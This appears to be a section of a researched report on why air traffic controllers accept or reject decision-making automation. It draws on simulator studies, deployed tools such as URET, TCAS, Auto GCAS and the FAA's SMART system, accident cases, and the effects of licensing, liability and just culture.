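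If controllers have no fixed set of preferences, a rejection is often weak evidence of how somebody feels about machines, and there is a limit to what a tool can achieve by copying its user. Westin and colleagues nonetheless suggest that a new tool should start with advice that closely matches each controller's style and move gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. This might well work, but it should make people a little uneasy because, as Westin notes, matching a person's style can raise acceptance whether or not the tool performs well. A tool that copies its user will also copy the user's mistakes. Controllers also hand traffic over to one another, which is easier if everyone works in roughly the same way.

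### Help that arrives uninvited

In MUFASA the advice came up once in every run. A tool in service would also need a rule for when to offer it. One idea is adaptive support, which switches on when the person seems to need help and off again afterwards. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, built a version that detected "self-complicating" decisions, where a controller solves one conflict by causing another. After one, two or three of these, depending on the setting, the tool proposed solutions for 30 seconds. Any proposal that the person neither accepted nor rejected within 15 seconds went into effect, so this was management by exception.

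Eighteen students and staff at TU Delft tried the tool, and the researchers excluded two of them for poor performance. Participants created fewer new conflicts when the tool stepped in early. With the most sensitive setting, which had the tool active about a quarter of the time, they caused an average of eight extra conflicts in a scenario that began with nine, compared with three when the software ran alone. IJtsma and colleagues attribute most of that difference to participants rejecting the tool's advice.

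The participants accepted about 85% of the proposals, but they found the help annoying. With the more sensitive settings, frustration and effort were higher and acceptability ratings were slightly lower. The paper concludes that acceptance decreased, which is a little strong, because the drop was not statistically significant and the typical rating stayed between 7 and 8 out of 10, where 8 means acceptable without improvement.

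The participants' complaints are more informative than their ratings. "Sometimes I had another plan in my head," one said. Participants often knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting paths because they meant to turn one of them again a minute later. The software had no record of that plan, so it treated the first step as an error and interrupted with a different solution. This kind of help can irritate people who don't care at all about who has authority. Professional controllers probably plan further ahead than students do, and IJtsma and colleagues expect that they would be more frustrated. The researchers suggest that adaptive tools should help people take in information and leave the whole decision to the human.

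### A tool that controllers consulted and then ignored

A 2012 NASA simulation seems at first to support this advice. *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools*, by Gomez, Martin and colleagues, describes its four conditions, meant as stages on the way to a highly automated system. The first resembled present-day work. The second added planning aids and 20% more traffic. In the third, with 50% more traffic, a controller who saw a conflict could ask a program called the auto-resolver for a solution, then send it to the aircraft or do something else. In the fourth, with about twice today's traffic, the automation found conflicts, chose solutions and sent them to the cockpit by itself, while controllers supervised and dealt with exceptions.

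In the third condition, controllers asked the auto-resolver for a solution 22% of the time and rejected 54% of the solutions they got. If those figures can simply be multiplied, it settled about one conflict in ten. Controllers rated it "quite accurate", and their confidence in its advice averaged 5.5 out of 7, so a low opinion of it doesn't explain the low use. Gomez and colleagues conclude that controllers treated the program as a source of information and kept the decision for themselves. Some of the low use, though, came from a technical limit. The auto-resolver only worked for aircraft that could receive instructions digitally, and half of them couldn't.

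The questionnaire alone would have made the same controllers look like enthusiastic users. After each run they listed the tools they had used, and at least 80% of the lists included the auto-resolver. Both figures can be true, because a controller who consulted the tool only once in 40 minutes had still used it.

Controllers' ratings of the four conditions don't match the surveys. On a ten-point scale of acceptability, they gave present-day work 8.75. They gave the third condition, in which the machine advised them, 6.75, and the fourth, in which the machine decided and acted, 9. Acceptance therefore didn't keep falling as the machine took over the decisions.

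Safety followed a similar pattern. Of the 25 genuine losses of separation in the simulation, 15 happened in the third condition. The fourth condition had nearly the same number of predicted conflicts but at most four losses. Gomez and colleagues think the third condition gave controllers the worst of both arrangements, because they still worked out their own solution to each conflict and also had to monitor the software. If that's right, asking for approval at every step can make a tool less acceptable, because checking its work takes as long as doing it.

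There are several reasons to be cautious about the 9. *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, reports that the participants were FAA managers, one of them recently retired, and that only five of the seven worked a radar position. They met the conditions in the same order, so they had practised for days before reaching the last. The fourth condition also made the automation responsible for separation, which relieves the controller of a large worry. Nobody asked the participants to handle double the traffic by hand, so the 9 may partly mean that automation is the only sensible way to do an otherwise impossible job. Controllers could still switch the automation off for any aircraft they wanted to handle themselves.

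Still, the NASA participants' rankings of individual tools suggest that they had real preferences. For conflicts less than about three minutes away, they ranked fully automatic resolution first, no tool second and written advice last. For conflicts further ahead, they ranked the auto-resolver that waits for the controller's approval first and the fully automatic version second. They were most willing to hand over the decision when time was short. The six Maastricht controllers in de Rooij's first experiment said the opposite before it began. They wanted to keep short-term decisions and hand over longer-term planning. They were giving their views on automation in general, while the NASA participants had just worked with automated tools.

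### Giving away whole flights

If sharing each conflict causes the trouble, one alternative is de Rooij's scheme, which divides the traffic so that either the machine or the controller handles each flight completely. Six controllers each worked a 95-minute run with 104 flights, and could hand any flight to the automation or take it back at any time. The automation solved conflicts between its own flights by changing their height, without needing approval. The controller solved any conflict between an automated flight and one of their own.

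Before the run, the controllers agreed, most of them strongly, that a human should ultimately be in charge, and after a short training session they had very little trust in this automation. But during the run they kept only 23% of the total flight time under manual control. Even the controller who was shown a suggestion to keep every flight under manual control gave the automation more than 80% of the flight time.

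This is the largest gap in the simulator evidence between what controllers said and what they did, and their actions were more favourable to the machine. The gap is smaller than it looks, however. Controllers commonly delegated a flight once it had nearly reached the height at which it would leave the sector and had no conflicts left. Such a flight needs hardly any decisions but may stay on the screen for another ten minutes, so 77% of the flight time could be a much smaller share of the decisions. The controllers had also chosen the flights themselves, and most of them rejected the idea of giving the automation a whole region to run.

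One controller let the automation handle almost everything for an hour, then took back a good number of flights and redirected them, calling this a test. The controller had claimed to be comfortable just monitoring, but de Rooij wonders whether boredom was the reason, which would fit the complaint Bekier's interviewees made about quiet shifts. Ninety minutes is far too short to show how this affects a controller's willingness to use the tool.

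In a later, more realistic trial, controllers preferred a scheme that allocated flights by how much they interacted with other traffic to one that allocated them by traffic flow. De Rooij concluded that the automation should be able to give all the instructions a controller can, and should know the agreements with neighbouring centres, so that it and the controller don't create conflicts for each other.

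The CODA project, which Veyrié and colleagues describe, offers controllers two modes close to those that MUFASA compared, but only for routine tasks. In one mode, the assistant proposes to take over a task and waits for approval. In the stronger mode, it takes the task, announces this and allows a short time for a veto. In the design workshops, controllers asked for a longer, adjustable veto window and the right to take a task back until it becomes final. One complaint was that "you cannot see what CODA is doing". The evidence is thin, since only two controllers attended the final workshop and the workshops did not test performance. But the controllers seemed prepared to work with a veto, since their requests were about how it should work.

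Controllers' willingness to delegate a task depended on its purpose. Under CODA's rules, the assistant may handle a direct route that shortens a flight, provided it causes no conflict, but the controller must handle the same route if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart.

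## Decision tools that went into service and tools that were rejected

Aviation agencies have tried since the early 1980s to automate controllers' decisions for live traffic. Three of the best-known programmes aimed to have computers resolve conflicts between aircraft, but none led to a computer doing so in service. In the cockpit, however, automated systems override people, including controllers, and most pilots accept this.

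### Programmes that set out to solve conflicts

Engineers at the non-profit MITRE Corporation designed the FAA's programme, Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), in three steps. The first would warn controllers of conflicts well ahead, and the second would also suggest solutions. In the third, the computer would solve conflicts and send the clearances itself, while controllers handled the exceptions. The third step is at about level 7 on the ten-level scale.

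Only AERA's first step, which gave warnings, reached controllers, as a separate tool called URET. AERA depended on a new generation of computers for the control centres, and the FAA cancelled much of that project in 1994 after years of delays and rising costs. Controllers never got the chance to refuse the third step, which would have made decisions itself. They might well have refused it, but AERA's fate is mostly evidence about large government software projects, not about the tipping point.

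ARC 2000, a more ambitious project at the European agency Eurocontrol, was meant to have the computer work out a conflict-free path for every aircraft, in height and time as well as position, with little or no part for the controller. Eurocontrol later used the same mathematics in a display called HIPS. The computer still calculated the zones where a conflict would occur, but controllers decided how to move a flight's path out of them. MUFASA's ring of safe headings follows the same idea.

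Eurocontrol's next attempt, the Conflict Resolution Assistant (CORA), only gave advice. Its researchers, including Barry Kirwan and Mary Flynn, studied how controllers solve conflicts and collected their rules of thumb, such as turning the slower aircraft behind the faster one. They hoped that controllers would accept suggestions that resembled their own solutions. Researchers later called this approach strategic conformance, and MUFASA's results suggest that it was sensible. But CORA's suggestions did not become a standard part of the job either. European centres did adopt the medium-term alert, which only warns controllers.

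Of the three tools, CORA fits a simple account of the tipping point least well. Controllers say they like tools that only advise, as CORA does, but it still didn't catch on.

### A warning tool that controllers used for something else

URET, the User Request Evaluation Tool, required even less of controllers. It compared flight plans and radar tracks to warn of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, and it let controllers test a change of route or height before issuing it, but it did not choose solutions. The FAA tried it at Indianapolis and Memphis in the 1990s and had it in all its continental en route centres by about 2006.

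URET was a success by the usual measure of deployment. Controllers liked that it put flight details on a screen, so they no longer had to keep paper strips. But Tatjana Bolic, who studied how US centres took the tool up, found that controllers set it aside in conflict situations, the ones its designers had built it for.

There are good practical reasons for this. URET was at the desk of the second controller, who plans ahead, while the radar controller deals with conflicts that are close. It also relied only on what people had typed into the system. If a controller turned a flight by radio and didn't enter the new heading, URET went on predicting the old path and could warn of a conflict that no longer existed. A controller in the middle of solving a problem has little use for a tool that doesn't reflect what they have just done. The students in IJtsma and colleagues' experiment had the same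 complaint about software that didn't take their plans into account.

So controllers can ignore a tool at level 1 as well as one at level 6. URET also shows that being in service is weak evidence of acceptance. Its adoption was complete if measured by the number of centres that had it, but much lower if measured by the number of conflicts controllers solved with it.

### A tool that controllers had to use

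Some tools leave controllers no such freedom. NATS, the main air traffic control provider in the UK, introduced Time Based Separation for arrivals at Heathrow in 2015. Aircraft leave turbulence behind them, so controllers must keep a gap between landing aircraft. The old rules set that gap as a distance, which wastes time in a headwind. If the gap is four miles and aircraft approach at 150 knots in still air, the second lands 96 seconds after the first. A 40-knot headwind cuts their speed over the ground to 110 knots, so the gap grows to 131 seconds and landings fall from about 37 an hour to 27.

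Strong wind clears the turbulence faster, so controllers can safely keep aircraft 96 seconds apart and let the distance between them shrink to a little under three miles. Nobody can calculate that distance for every pair of aircraft while talking to pilots, so a computer does it. It marks on the radar screen where the next aircraft should be, and the controller decides how to get it there.

The tool therefore took over a decision that controllers had never made themselves, because a table in the rulebook set it. Controllers lost a fixed number that they knew by heart and could check by eye. In the doctoral thesis *The Influence Automation is having on Air Traffic Control*, Pybus (2022) studied how this felt by interviewing controllers who had to use the new system, having them sort cards with words for its effect on their role, and asking them to comment on the analysis. According to the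 thesis, the change upset controllers' earlier ideas of what made the service safe. Pybus stresses the emotional side of such changes and recommends that innovators involve controllers in developing the tools and build trust between those who promote a technology and those who have to use it.

The interviews can't show whether controllers would have chosen the tool, because NATS didn't give them a choice. Pybus was also a manager at NATS, which sponsored the research. Controllers may have been more careful with a manager than with an outsider, or blunter if they hoped that somebody senior would finally listen. An employer can make people use a tool, but Pybus argues that the full benefit comes only when people embrace a new system and find their own ways to use it, which an employer can't order them to do.

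### When the pilot must obey the machine

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is carried on the aircraft and works independently of controllers on the ground. About once a second it queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time to closest approach. At cruising height it alerts the pilot to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds it instructs the pilot to manoeuvre, always by climbing, descending, or limiting a climb or descent. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. The pilot should respond within five seconds.

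Thirty-five seconds is very late by a controller's standards. Two airliners flying at 480 knots on a collision course at right angles close at about 680 knots, so they are only six and a half miles apart when TCAS issues its instruction. The controller has only seconds left to stop them coming within the required five miles of each other.

TCAS is only at level 4 on the ten-level scale, because it proposes one solution and the pilot flies it by hand. Whether the pilot has any real choice depends entirely on the rules about when to obey it, and in 2002 those rules were unclear.

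On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly children on a school trip and a Boeing 757 freighter were both flying at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich, where one controller, Peter Nielsen, was working two desks while a colleague rested. Maintenance on the main radar system had disabled the visual conflict alert. The phone lines to neighbouring centres were also down, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through.

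Nielsen noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS ordered a climb and the Boeing's TCAS ordered a descent, which the Boeing's crew followed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Nielsen then repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

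Everyone would have survived if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed the collision-avoidance system. Nielsen, the controller, had given the Boeing no new instruction, so its crew would have obeyed him by staying level.

| | Boeing descends, as TCAS ordered | Boeing stays level, as the controller had cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS ordered** | Tupolev passes above | Tupolev passes above |
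| **Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered** | Collision | Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

The lower right cell is inferred from the heights, and the Boeing might have moved for other reasons. But it illustrates why a crew couldn't work out the safe action from its own information. The safe action depended on which instruction the other crew would follow, and the two crews had different manuals. The German accident investigators found that the international rules and the operators' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described TCAS as an additional aid and put the controller's instructions first.

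Two airliners had nearly collided in a similar way over Japan in January 2001, after a controller mixed up two flight numbers and told the wrong airliner to descend. Its TCAS issued a climb command, but the captain followed the controller, and about 100 people were hurt when the crew swerved to miss the other aircraft.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who hears that a pilot is following a TCAS order must not try to change that aircraft's path. Until the emergency is over, the controller is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects.

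There was a good case for choosing TCAS over the controller. It was in both cockpits, it coordinated the two manoeuvres, and it kept working when the radar room was short of staff and equipment. A controller can see a third aircraft and has information that TCAS lacks, but with half a minute left, that rarely outweighs the value of everybody following the same instruction.

Pilots still did not always obey TCAS after the rule was written. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that only 13% of pilots around Boston responded to TCAS orders as quickly and firmly as the designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Some of those 24% probably had the other aircraft in sight and judged that they were safe, which is reasonable in clear weather near an airport, though a pilot may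 be looking at the wrong aircraft. Airbus later developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself. This removes the last step that pilots were getting wrong and moves TCAS up the scale of automation, without changing whose decision is supposed to prevail.

### Who went on trial

In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed Nielsen at his home near Zurich. Swiss prosecutors later charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent homicide, and in September 2007 a court convicted four of them. Three managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth was fined. The court held the four responsible for conditions such as leaving one person alone on the night shift.

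The Japanese courts, by contrast, held the front-line controllers responsible. The trainee who had confused the flight numbers and the controller supervising that trainee were acquitted at first, but a higher court convicted both in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld their suspended sentences in 2010. They were convicted for their wrong instruction even though TCAS had given the correct one in that cockpit.

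A controller who knows these cases has a reason to want to make the decision, apart from pride or interest in the work. If a collision will lead to court anyway, it is better to have chosen the heading than to have to explain letting a computer choose it. But the 2003 rule suggests that controllers might react differently if they lost responsibility along with authority. It removed both, only while the machine was in charge, and NASA's simulation did something similar in the condition that its participants rated highest.

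### A fighter that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014, can move the aircraft without the pilot, unlike TCAS. Pilots of fast jets sometimes fly into the ground because they are looking at a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn, when the force drains blood from the brain. Older systems sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

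Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled wings level and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre or switch the system off. This is roughly level 7, since the system acts first and the pilot learns of it by feeling the manoeuvre.

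The system's designers ranked their aims in an unusual order: do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. So it waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Acting a few seconds earlier would prevent a few more accidents, but it would also take control from pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they would turn the system off.

Nhut Ho, Joseph Lyons and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year of service and reported in 2017 that pilots generally trusted it and had received it well. Its reliability and stories about colleagues it had saved increased their trust, while worries about unwanted activations reduced it. This is weak evidence, because the interviews covered only pilots willing to talk and Air Force researchers had a stake in the result. But the Air Force has since credited the system with saving more than ten pilots,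 and everybody in a squadron hears about a save.

### Why pilots let these machines win

TCAS and Auto GCAS share three features that a tool like AERA's third step would lack. First, they act rarely. Eurocontrol's guide to collision avoidance gives a rate of about one TCAS order per thousand flying hours on short-haul aircraft, so an airline pilot may see one a year or fewer, whereas a controller solves conflicts all day. Second, they act when only seconds remain, too late for anybody to discuss the options. Third, the rule for whose decision prevails is simple enough to remember under stress.

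TCAS and Auto GCAS also act after the human has failed. By the time TCAS gives an order, the controller's plan has gone wrong, and Auto GCAS acts only when the pilot should have acted and hasn't. AERA's third step would have handled each conflict before the controller got to it. A pilot can regard Auto GCAS as a backup, but a controller would have to regard that kind of AERA as a replacement. This may be the most important difference, and it fits EASA's survey, whose respondents preferred an automatic go-around to an AI that replaced the controller.

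Both machines have all of these features, so two cases can't show which ones matter for acceptance. Boeing's MCAS software on the 737 MAX shows that the features aren't enough by themselves. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling, and it was supposed to act rarely, in an emergency, with little time to spare. But it relied on a single sensor, it could act repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. When the sensor failed, crews had to fight software they hadn't heard of. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet. Pilots had never really accepted MCAS, because nobody had asked them, and its rare activation made things worse by giving them no chance to learn how it behaved.

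### SMART, a planning tool that met opposition anyway

In the newest case, the FAA chose the company Air Space Intelligence in June 2026 to build two linked systems under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. One replaces the data system that the national command centre uses to balance traffic against capacity. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), looks for congestion and delays days, weeks or months ahead, according to the FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

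The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a flow management system, a "planning layer" that leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Ryan's (2026) *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that specialists in Washington study the system's output and forward proposals to the command centre in Virginia. The centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

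Few designs stay further from the tipping point than SMART, but it met opposition within a day of its launch over the Washington area on 21 September. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), said that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of the system (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from northern Virginia, demanded an end to the tool, and Common Dreams reported his objection under the headline *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* (2026). Some would-be passengers wrote on social media that SMART would kill people.

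*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that by 2 October a conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had already relieved some of Beyer's worries. So part of the objection was probably uncertainty about what the tool did. Air Space Intelligence had met the same uncertainty at Alaska Airlines, whose dispatchers plan routes with the company's software. Bret Peyton of the airline told OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that it took a while to persuade dispatchers that the software was "a decision-making aid" and would not "run rogue". Peyton had an interest in describing the outcome as a success, but the airline did make the case to its dispatchers, whereas NATCA's complaint is that the FAA left controllers out.

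On 9 October more than two dozen other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They had heard that front-line safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. They warned that overworked people lean too heavily on automated advice, as MUFASA's busier controllers may have done. Five days later, Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* that Democrats on the House transportation committee wanted Congress's audit office to review how the FAA had assessed the risks.

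In the October letter, the lawmakers asked whether controllers could override a SMART recommendation after their facility's managers had accepted it. FAA officials had said that controllers could "choose to heed or ignore" the recommendations, according to a New York Times report cited in *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool* (Willis, 2026). By Ryan's account, local managers make that choice. If Ryan is right, controllers may have no more say over a SMART plan that a manager has approved than over any other order from above. The ten-level scale doesn't cover this arrangement because it includes only one human.

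Rather than pause, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres on 10 November, 50 days into what the lawmakers understood to be a 90-day evaluation. The reported plan in September had been to cover the country by 2028. The FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since the launch, or three to four a day, saving each about ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The savings may be real, but 180 flights is far too few to show that the system is safe. The figure also shows little about whether managers find SMART's advice worth taking, because the FAA didn't say how many recommendations they turned down.

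Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, because the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They said they had still seen no proof that the FAA had properly validated the system, and raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. They gave the agency until 30 November to reply.

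The critics complain about testing, training, secrecy and speed, and hardly at all about a machine taking decisions from controllers. Politics also plays a part, since the November letter came from one party and the programme belongs to the other party's administration. NATCA's statement is about being left out, and a union can want to be consulted on a tool it would otherwise welcome. But the case is a warning against treating the level of automation as the main influence on how people receive a tool, because an agency can leave every decision to people and still lose the trust of those it needs by the way it introduces the tool.

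### Where agencies have drawn the line

The machine's role in these cases varies with the time left before a possible collision, a pattern that the ten levels don't show. Months to hours ahead, machines propose plans and managers approve them, as with SMART. From about 20 minutes down to the last minute, machines warn and controllers choose, as with URET and the European alerts. In the last half minute or so, the machine's choice prevails. Every programme that tried to take the decision from controllers in the middle period either gave it back or never got as far as taking it.

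The rankings of tools in NASA's simulation roughly match this, so the line may partly follow what controllers want. But agencies had other reasons to draw it there. A plan for tomorrow can be wrong without hurting anybody. A TCAS order can be crude, because the alternative is a likely collision. In the middle stretch, a solution has to be safe, efficient and compatible with the surrounding traffic, and a bad one can create a new danger. De Rooij noted that no algorithm provably meets this much higher standard. An agency that couldn't certify such a tool would have left the decision with controllers even if they had all wanted to give it up.

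## How licensing, liability and regulation shape acceptance in aviation

Certification is one of several features of air traffic control that could lead people to reject a machine that makes decisions, even if they had no objection to such machines in themselves. Controllers also work under personal licences, risk prosecution for mistakes, usually have only one possible employer in their country, and often belong to strong unions. Almost none of this applies to programmers. If these features cause the tipping point, the surveys of controllers are weak evidence of how programmers will treat AI agents and somewhat better evidence of how doctors will.

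### A licence in one person's name

Under the European Union's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), controllers demonstrate their competence with a licence, and the rating on it shows what kind of service they may provide. The regulation also sets the conditions under which an authority can suspend or revoke the licence, according to SKYbrary's reference page *Regulation 2015/340*. Under the rules EASA publishes, controllers also need valid endorsements to work, including one for their own unit. The unit endorsement lasts at most three years, and renewing it requires a minimum number of working hours and a check of practical skill.

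The licence could make controllers wary of a level 6 tool, because they might lose the right to work if it issued a bad clearance while they were on duty. A tool that solved every conflict would also leave them less practised for their next check. But the licence protects their jobs, because an employer can't replace a licensed controller with somebody cheaper who watches the machine. Controllers therefore have less reason to worry about losing some of their work to it.

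That security depends on what the licence covers. IFATCA (2025) describes a proposed "system-based" licence that would focus on technology rather than a controller's knowledge of particular airspace. Better tools strengthen the case for such a licence, which would let a provider move controllers between sectors much more freely. Some controllers may therefore object less to the tool than to its effect on the value of their licence.

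### Controllers in court

In September 1976 a British and a Yugoslav airliner collided near Zagreb, killing all 176 people on board. A court sentenced Gradimir Tasić, a controller who had been working the upper sector without an assistant, to seven years in prison. Controllers petitioned for his release, and he got out after a little over two years. In October 2001 an airliner taking off in fog from Linate airport in Milan hit a business jet that had strayed onto the runway, and 118 people died. The airport had been without a working ground radar for almost two years. In 2004 a court sentenced the ground controller to eight years in prison and convicted three managers and officials, two of whom were later cleared on appeal.

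Few controllers ever face charges, but the profession is small and controllers remember the cases. A controller might conclude from them that better automation is needed, since both men were working with poor support and a good tool might have saved them. But a controller could just as reasonably conclude that courts look for a person to blame, and will blame whoever is at the desk when a machine fails.

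A case in medicine makes the second conclusion more plausible. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, overrode a safeguard on an automated medicine cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and gave it to a patient, who died. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. Her defence argued that nurses at the hospital routinely used the override, while prosecutors stressed the warnings she had missed. Medical staff who know the case have a reason to do what a machine recommends even when they doubt it.

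### Protection for honest mistakes

Aviation addresses the fear of punishment with "just culture". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), this means not punishing front-line staff for actions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", while not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The purpose is to get people to report mistakes so that others can learn from them. Controllers' unions care about this a lot, and the *European Just Culture Declaration*, hosted by their coordinating body ATCEUC, extends the protection to anyone mentioned in a report as well as the person who files it.

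The protection has gaps. The exceptions quoted on the reference page *European Union Regulations* include "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk". National criminal law also still applies, so the rules might not have kept either controller out of court. When the European Parliament approved the text, the transport workers' federation ETF (2014) welcomed the removal of the vague term "gross negligence" from the definition, but the published definition includes it. Langejan (2023), in *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'*, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect one European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends. In its own review, the European Commission reports difficulties in putting the just culture provisions into practice.

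Just culture ought to raise acceptance of new tools, since people can try them and admit what went wrong. But it depends on judging whether a controller's actions were commensurate with their training. That is hard to do when, as IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) points out, controllers get no formal training on AI.

### How much blame would it take?

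A simple model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how far liability can explain a refusal. Suppose a controller decides 1,000 conflicts a year and gets one in 50,000 wrong, while a machine would get one in 100,000 wrong. On average, the controller would make an error every 50 years and the machine every 100 years.

Let *C* be the blame a controller bears for their own error, and *M* the blame they bear for the machine's. Deciding alone brings an average of 0.02 × *C* in blame a year, and letting the machine decide brings 0.01 × *M*. Refusing the machine therefore protects the controller only if *M* is more than twice *C*.

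A controller who gets equal blame for both kinds of error should want the machine, because it cuts the chance of at least one error over a 35-year career from about 50% to about 30%. Liability alone doesn't explain why anyone would refuse a safer tool.

*M* may really be more than twice *C*, because letting a computer choose the heading is harder to defend in court than choosing it personally. However, people often blame an operator less when the equipment was at fault.

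More likely, the controller doesn't believe the error rates. Someone who thinks they get only one conflict in 200,000 wrong would expect the machine to double their risk, so they would have reason to refuse it even if they were blamed equally for its errors and their own. That belief is easy to hold, because at the model's rate of one error in 50 years, two-thirds of controllers would still have a clean record after 20 years and no sign from their own experience that the machine was better.

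Fear of liability also fails to explain where acceptance drops. IFATCA expects that a controller who ignored a tool's advice, sure that it was wrong, and then lost separation would almost certainly be held liable. This problem starts at level 4, as soon as a tool recommends a single solution, but controllers in surveys are fairly happy with tools that recommend. At level 5 the controller approves the turn by pressing a key, and the record shows who approved it. If fear of blame caused the tipping point, support should be weak at these levels and recover higher up, where the controller has less part in the decision, but Bekier found the reverse. The outsiders in Bekier's third study had their tipping point at the same level, though no court would hold them responsible for a clearance.

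### Equipment, employers, unions and time

Certification keeps a tool away from controllers until somebody has shown that it's safe. This holds back machines that decide, but it should make controllers readier to accept any that are certified. It also gives employers a reason to use only tools that advise. EASA (2026) told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September that a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but that a tool they rely on without such checks should be qualified in proportion to the risk. EASA was describing tools that approved organisations use, a wider category than controllers' displays. But under a rule like this, a tool's cost jumps when people stop checking it, so an employer could have its own tipping point even if it doesn't care who holds authority.

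Most countries have a single provider for high-altitude traffic, so one organisation's policy determines which tools every controller doing that work uses. Airservices Australia does not use AI for "any decision making", according to its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* (2025), and a controller there who wants a level 6 tool can't get one by changing jobs. At Heathrow, by contrast, NATS required controllers to use its spacing tool. With a single provider, there is also no competitor whose good experience with a tool might persuade doubtful controllers.

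Unions can slow a tool's adoption or make the tool acceptable by negotiating its terms, as NATCA might have done with SMART if the FAA had involved it. They also have a reason to oppose even a good tool. IFATCA's Marc Baumgartner writes that the success of large language models has led many in the industry to hope it can end its dependence on a few specialists, who in rare cases can "blackmail the system". A union that suspects its employer of thinking this way will see a tool that can run a sector as a way to break strikes. In the United States, federal controllers can't legally strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 for striking in 1981.

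A controller's error can kill people within minutes. This should make people less willing to accept a machine when nobody would have time to undo its mistakes, and more willing when it is faster than any person, as TCAS is in the last half minute before a possible collision.

| Feature of air traffic control | Software work | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal licence | Hardly ever | Yes | Many brokers and advisers |
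| Prosecution for honest mistakes | Hardly ever | Rare, but patients sue | Rare; regulators mostly fine firms |
| Protection for reporting errors | Custom at some companies | Partial, varies by country | Mostly for whistleblowers |
| Official approval of the tool | Hardly ever | Yes, if it counts as a medical device | Firms test their own trading software |
| One main employer | No | In some countries | No |
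| Strong union or professional body | Seldom | Usually | Seldom |
| Errors that kill within minutes | Rare, and many are reversible | Sometimes | No, but large losses in minutes |

Medicine is the closest match to air traffic control, and software is the furthest from it. Finance resembles air traffic control mainly in its speed. In August 2012, faulty trading software lost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. US regulators fined the company, and nobody went to prison. Firms kept letting software trade, which suggests that people can accept fast and expensive machine errors when a company pays for them.

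### Who should answer for the machine

IFATCA's policy is that AI should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO", the air traffic controller. Under the same policy, a controller's responsibility should shrink as automation increases and the ability to intervene falls. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) adds that controllers should not be liable when an automated advisory causes a loss of separation, so in the model's terms IFATCA wants *M* to be zero.

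Concern about blame does not fully explain why IFATCA insists that controllers keep the decision. The 2024 review suggests another concern: automation can take away the challenge that is one of the main reasons controllers enjoy their profession. IFATCA's policy calls for automation that enhances job satisfaction, but the review proposed asking only that automation take satisfaction into account, because new tools can easily reduce it.

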